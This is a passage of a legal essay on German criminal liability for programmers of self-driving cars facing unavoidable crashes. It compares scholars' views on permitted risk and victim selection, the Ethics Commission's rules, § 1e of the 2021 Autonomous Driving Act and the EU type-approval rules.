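Weigend and Wörner still disagree about choosing a victim. German lawyers call a group of people who face the same danger a "community of danger". Examples include the crew of a balloon that will crash unless the captain throws two of them overboard, and two climbers on a rope that can hold only one. The prevailing view is that killing some members of the group is unlawful even if everyone would otherwise die, because somebody has to select the victims. Wörner thinks this view is correct in principle. Suppose a car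 will kill three people if it goes straight on and one if it turns left. Under Weigend's reasoning the programmer may choose either path, but under the prevailing view he may not select the one person on the left.

Wörner suggests a way to avoid this objection, starting from programmers' general duty to reduce danger and avoid collisions in road traffic. On her account, if a car is programmed to swerve and avoid everyone but still kills someone, the death raises only a question of negligence, which permitted risk may limit. She leaves the details to later work. Her suggestion fits a car that tries to miss everyone better than one whose software calculates that turning left will kill one person and turns left for that reason. Joerden points out in Hilgendorf's collection that a programmer who knows of a risk of killing and accepts it acts with intent under German law, so negligence would be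 the wrong category.

Coca-Vila is closer to Weigend here. If a car that cannot brake approaches pedestrians who are walking in the road, he sees no reason to prefer those whom it would miss if the driver did nothing, because all of them are in the same legal position. If their claims are equal, the law requires the programmer to fulfil only one of them. He would not give a person worse odds in a lottery merely for standing alone. He is more hesitant if the people at risk are in separate motorway lanes, because a lane gives some indication of where the car should go.

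Wörner and Coca-Vila therefore both need a boundary between people already in danger and people who are not. A pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb may count as already in danger, while a companion half a metre behind counts as uninvolved. For Weigend the boundary makes no difference, because the programmer has the same duty not to kill either of them.

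## Judging the program before any crash: permitted risk, the Ethics Commission and the 2021 Act

Weigend, Wörner and Coca-Vila ask what the programmer owes to each person near the car. Other lawyers judge the program as of the moment the manufacturer releases it. Nobody knows then who will be X1, X2 or Y, or whether the crash will ever happen, so these lawyers consider the risk the program creates for everyone on or beside the road.

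Suppose a person knows only that they will be one of the three and is equally likely to be any of them. If the car always stays on course, X1 and X2 die, so this person has a two-thirds chance of dying. If the car always swerves, only Y dies, and the chance is one third. Anyone who wants to live would choose the swerve, including the person who later turns out to be Y. With n people in the car's path and one beside it, the chances of dying are n/(n + 1) if the car stays on course and 1/(n + 1) if it swerves, so the advantage of swerving grows with the size of the group.

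Real people are not equally likely to be in each position. Let q be the probability that a particular person, if they are one of the three, is Y. That person dies with probability 1 − q if the car stays on course and q if it swerves, so they benefit from the swerve only if q is below one half. Someone who walks everywhere, keeps to the pavement and seldom crosses a road might have a q of 0.7. A rule requiring the car to swerve would halve the number of deaths but raise this person's chance of dying from 0.3 to 0.7.

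### Permitted risk and its defenders

German criminal lawyers discuss this approach mainly as a question of permitted risk. Brian Valerius explains in Hilgendorf's collection that someone who takes such a risk and meets every duty of care is not liable for a resulting injury. The standard is what a careful and conscientious person in the same line of business would have done, judged beforehand. For industrial products, that usually means the current state of science and technology. Written guidelines are only evidence of it, since they can be out of date.

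Mitsch agrees with those who would apply permitted risk to every conceivable crash, including those that § 34 cannot justify. He gives no argument for this, but suspects that people would question the approval of self-driving cars if the technology were so primitive that it clearly increased the number of serious accidents.

He cites Hilgendorf, Schuster, Susanne Beck, Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers for the same solution, as well as Weigend's 2014 article with Gless. Hörnle and Wohlers also think Sander and Hollering are too pessimistic in warning against approving the cars hastily. Mitsch lists Sander, Hollering, Erb, Joerden and Engländer as opponents of permitted risk, although Engländer accepts it for harm to people already in the car's path.

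### Weigend's articles with Gless and Silverman

*Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (Gless and Weigend 2014) is mainly about machines that go wrong. In one example, a self-driving car cannot read a dirty give-way sign and injures a cyclist. The manufacturer might plead that nobody could foresee how the car would process its data. Gless and Weigend reply that a zoo director who lets a tiger out cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable. Anyone who releases a machine that learns must expect almost any kind of harm, so the requirement that harm be foreseeable hardly limits liability.

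If the usual strict duties of product safety applied in full, manufacturers might have to give up such machines. Gless and Weigend therefore propose a lower duty of care where the machine is useful enough. They think it unfair for a society that benefits from a technology to use criminal law to put all of its risks on the manufacturer. A company might be allowed to sell a self-driving car that had, in rare cases, stopped dead in an unplanned situation. They would be less tolerant of toys and combat drones. The company would still have to test the car, warn its users, follow reports of harm and, if necessary, recall it. Insurance or civil liability could compensate people harmed despite these precautions. Gless and Weigend would prefer a statute or regulation to set the limits of permitted risk for each type of machine.

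Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) make the same argument in English in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* They add that human failure causes most fatal accidents and that self-driving cars might reduce their number. If a carefully tested car still malfunctions, they would regard the person it injures as the victim of a risk that society has accepted. Once such cars are common, encountering one would be a normal risk of life, and manufacturers would be liable only for avoidable errors.

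Both articles deal with deliberate harm briefly and separately. An engineer who programs a car to run over cyclists uses the car as a tool and commits an intentional offence. At the end of the 2014 article, Gless and Weigend say the same of someone who knows that a machine, used as planned, may cause a particular criminal result and accepts this. This fairly describes a programmer who writes an instruction to swerve into Y.

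Weigend therefore did not necessarily change his mind in the 2017 article. A lower duty of care answers a charge of negligence, but he needed a defence for a programmer who, by the standard of his earlier work, acts with intent. Mitsch cites the 2014 article in support of permitted risk but does not count the 2017 article for or against it.

A footnote from 2016 is harder to reconcile with the later argument. In it, Gless and colleagues considered treating responsible risk-taking as a justification, but doubted whether anyone could explain to the victim of an out-of-control car that the harm was justified and that the victim must bear it without redress. Y could raise the same objection against a programmer who relies on a conflict of duties.

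### Deliberate instructions and residual risk

The main objection to applying permitted risk in these cases is that it was developed for dangers that remain after a manufacturer has tried to remove them. If a sensor mistakes Y for a shadow, the manufacturer will want to make sure this never happens again. But if the program compares two paths and selects the one with Y on it, the car is working as intended, and further testing would not help Y. Mitsch reports that Sander and Hollering think a death in such a dilemma could make somebody liable for intentional homicide.

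Gless and colleagues describe a man who persuades another to walk in a forest, hoping that a tree will fall on him. If a tree does kill the walker, German law does not attribute the death to the man who persuaded him, despite his intent, because he exposed the victim only to a normal risk of life. A defender of permitted risk could argue that a programmer's knowledge likewise does not turn an acceptable risk into a forbidden one.

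But the man in the forest has no control over the tree. He would be more like the programmer if he had rigged it to fall on one walker whenever it would otherwise hit two others. The chance that a given car will ever steer at a given passer-by is tiny, and a lawyer who considers only that figure will find the risk easy to accept. But once the conditions the programmer chose occur, Y's death is nearly certain.

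The judgment also depends on what the program is compared with. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill ten in every million pavement users each year. Self-driving cars that never swerve onto the pavement would kill four, and cars that swerve onto it to save larger groups would kill five. Pavement users are safer with either kind of self-driving car than with human drivers, but the swerving rule raises their risk from four to five for the benefit of other people. The general benefit of self-driving cars is a reason to allow them on the road, but it does not show that this rule is acceptable.

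### Hilgendorf on the number of victims

Hilgendorf holds that killing an innocent person in an emergency is always unlawful, even to save a hundred thousand others. But he thinks the law should distinguish degrees of wrongfulness and require as few deaths as possible. If numbers made no difference, he argues, nobody could object to a misanthropic developer's program that always killed the largest possible number of people.

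In a second example, a "Bavaria-friendly" program kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it. This example is less persuasive as an argument about numbers because, as Hilgendorf notes, people may object mainly to the unequal treatment of the two regions. His examples from existing law are stronger. Courts may consider the number of victims when they sentence a murderer. If the police can avert a danger equally well in two ways, they must choose the one that endangers fewer bystanders.

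He applies the principle to three children who jump in front of a car in a narrow street. The car will hit all three if it drives straight on, two if it steers right, and one if it steers left. Hilgendorf thinks the program must steer left. He finds a random generator unconvincing here, because it might kill all three when two could have lived, and nobody could explain that to the parents. He thinks letting each driver set the car's preferences in advance would only move the problem elsewhere.

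Hilgendorf decides differently when a car is heading for three badly injured people lying on the road and could avoid them only by killing a man at the roadside. He concludes that the program should not swerve, because only the three are in danger before the car turns, and turning would redistribute the chances of survival. He concedes that common morality is not entirely clear on the point. Hilgendorf, a leading supporter of permitted risk, thus agrees with Wörner rather than Weigend about steering at an uninvolved person.

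The boundary is hard to maintain if we judge the program in advance. Hilgendorf also discusses the captain of a crashing airliner, who must bring it down over thinly populated land instead of a town. He says the people in both places are in principle in equal danger while the plane is still far away. Road users are much further from a crash when the programmer writes the software. By the same reasoning, Y is then no safer than X1 and X2, and the program should minimize deaths among all three. Hilgendorf avoids this result by considering the moment when the car's system selects a path, when Y is safe and the others are not.

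### The Ethics Commission's rules

Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm in the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. The transport ministry (then the BMVI) appointed the commission's fourteen members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the motoring club ADAC and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. BMVI's *Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017) sets out the commission's rules, followed by explanations and open questions.

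Rule 2 allows approval of automated systems only if they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human drivers, which the Commission called a positive balance of risks. Rule 5 requires manufacturers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. Rules 7 to 9 concern the dilemmas that still do.

Under rule 7, protecting human life has the highest priority, and programmers must accept damage to property or harm to animals if this avoids injury to people. The Commission saw that this rule could fail, for example if damage to a tanker lorry caused a dangerous spill or a collision cut off the electricity supply of a whole city region. It kept the rule because it is technically feasible and reduces harm the most in most cases.

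Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. The Commission thought that nobody could regulate these clearly or program a response that is ethically beyond doubt, because they depend on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people involved. A court deciding whether to excuse a human driver looks back at the special circumstances, and the Commission did not think a programmer could readily turn such judgments into general instructions. It wanted an independent public body to evaluate experience with accidents.

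The Commission was also uneasy about who makes the decision. In its example, children are playing on a mountain road, and the driver can save them only by driving off a cliff. A human driver can choose whether to die, but in a fully automated car a programmer has already made that choice. The Commission feared a strong form of paternalism if the state prescribed the program.

Under Rule 9, programmers may not select victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental condition, or offset victims against one another. A general program to reduce the number of people injured "may be defensible" (*kann vertretbar sein*) under the rule. It also bars those who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved.

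The Commission justified allowing programs to reduce injuries on the ground that nobody can yet identify the victims at the time of programming, unlike in the hijacked aircraft and switchman cases. It thought a program to minimize victims could respect human dignity if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The program would then have been in the interest even of those it later killed. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the general risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

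The condition of equal reduction is hard to meet, and the person with a q of 0.7 would not meet it. The comparison with vaccination only partly fits for the same reason. A vaccine protects the person who takes the risk of side effects, whereas the swerve protects people on the road by endangering people beside it. The swerve benefits everyone only if the same people are in each position often enough.

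The Commission refused to extend this argument to Y. It held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others, and that any killing by an autonomous system is wrong. It thought the answer might be different if several people were already in immediate danger and the only aim was to save as many as possible. Its members did not finish this discussion to their satisfaction or agree on every point, and they recommended further research.

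Hilgendorf's distinction is one way to reconcile the rules. A program may reduce the number of victims among people already in danger, as with the three children, but it may not turn the car towards somebody who is safe, such as Y. But the Commission allows the reduction because nobody knows the victims in advance, and that reason applies to Y as much as to the children. To protect Y, the Commission has to argue from the situation on the road, as Wörner and Coca-Vila do from the start.

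The rule also leaves the meaning of "uninvolved" unclear. If it means people who take no part in creating traffic risks, it may cover a pedestrian on the pavement but not a motorist in the next lane, even though that motorist is in no danger unless the car changes lanes.

Since the Commission regarded every such death as wrong, it also had to explain why a company may sell the cars. It used airbags as an example of permitted risk. If an airbag goes off by mistake and kills someone, the death is still wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to reduce the danger. This reasoning fits a swerve caused by a faulty sensor better than one the programmer intended.

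Mitsch and Wörner do not report what Weigend thought of these rules. His doubt that sensors could determine why someone is in the road supports the Commission's caution in rule 8. But his conclusion that the programmer may lawfully choose either path is incompatible with rule 9 if Y counts as uninvolved.

### The 2021 Act and the European rules

In July 2021 the Autonomous Driving Act amended the Road Traffic Act to cover cars that drive themselves within an approved operating area. A human "technical supervisor" must be available but need not watch the car constantly. Under the definition in § 1d, which Kirchmair (2021) quotes in *Mit Auto-Autos gegen die Klimakrise?*, such a car performs the driving task independently, without a person driving it.

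§ 1e(2) requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one of several different legal interests, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics. Parliament thus adopted only part of what the BMVI commission had proposed.

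| Question | Ethics Commission, rules 7 and 9 | § 1e Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| People or property? | People first | Human life has the highest priority |
| Selection by age, sex and similar features? | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Offsetting victims? | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Reducing the number of people hurt? | A general program may be defensible | Harm reduction required, numbers not mentioned |
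| Sacrificing uninvolved people? | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

The provision's wording does not settle whether a car may be programmed to choose by the number of victims. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members, and a manufacturer could argue that one death instead of two reduces harm. But a general duty to reduce harm is a weak basis for deliberately killing Y, especially after the Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment. A court could read the provision as requiring fewer deaths only among people already in danger. It could also accept a random choice, which does not depend on personal characteristics.

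Gless and Weigend had hoped that legislation would define the permitted risk. Section 1e does so for personal characteristics, but a programmer who must decide whether the car should swerve into Y still has to rely on the general criminal law. Compliance with the Act would help a manufacturer accused of negligence, but much less one accused of intentional killing, because the Act does not expressly authorize the swerve.

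Kirchmair criticizes the assumption that automated control necessarily makes traffic better for the environment. He argues that the result depends above all on suitable legal rules. The same caution applies to safety, because a risk is permitted only if the expected benefit is real.

The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, contain a similar ban on weighting by personal characteristics. They also forbid giving the protection of people outside the vehicle a lower priority than that of people inside it. A program that always put saving the occupant ahead of saving a pedestrian would breach this requirement, even if Weigend's reasoning allows it. The Regulation does not specify whether a car should choose the path with fewer victims.
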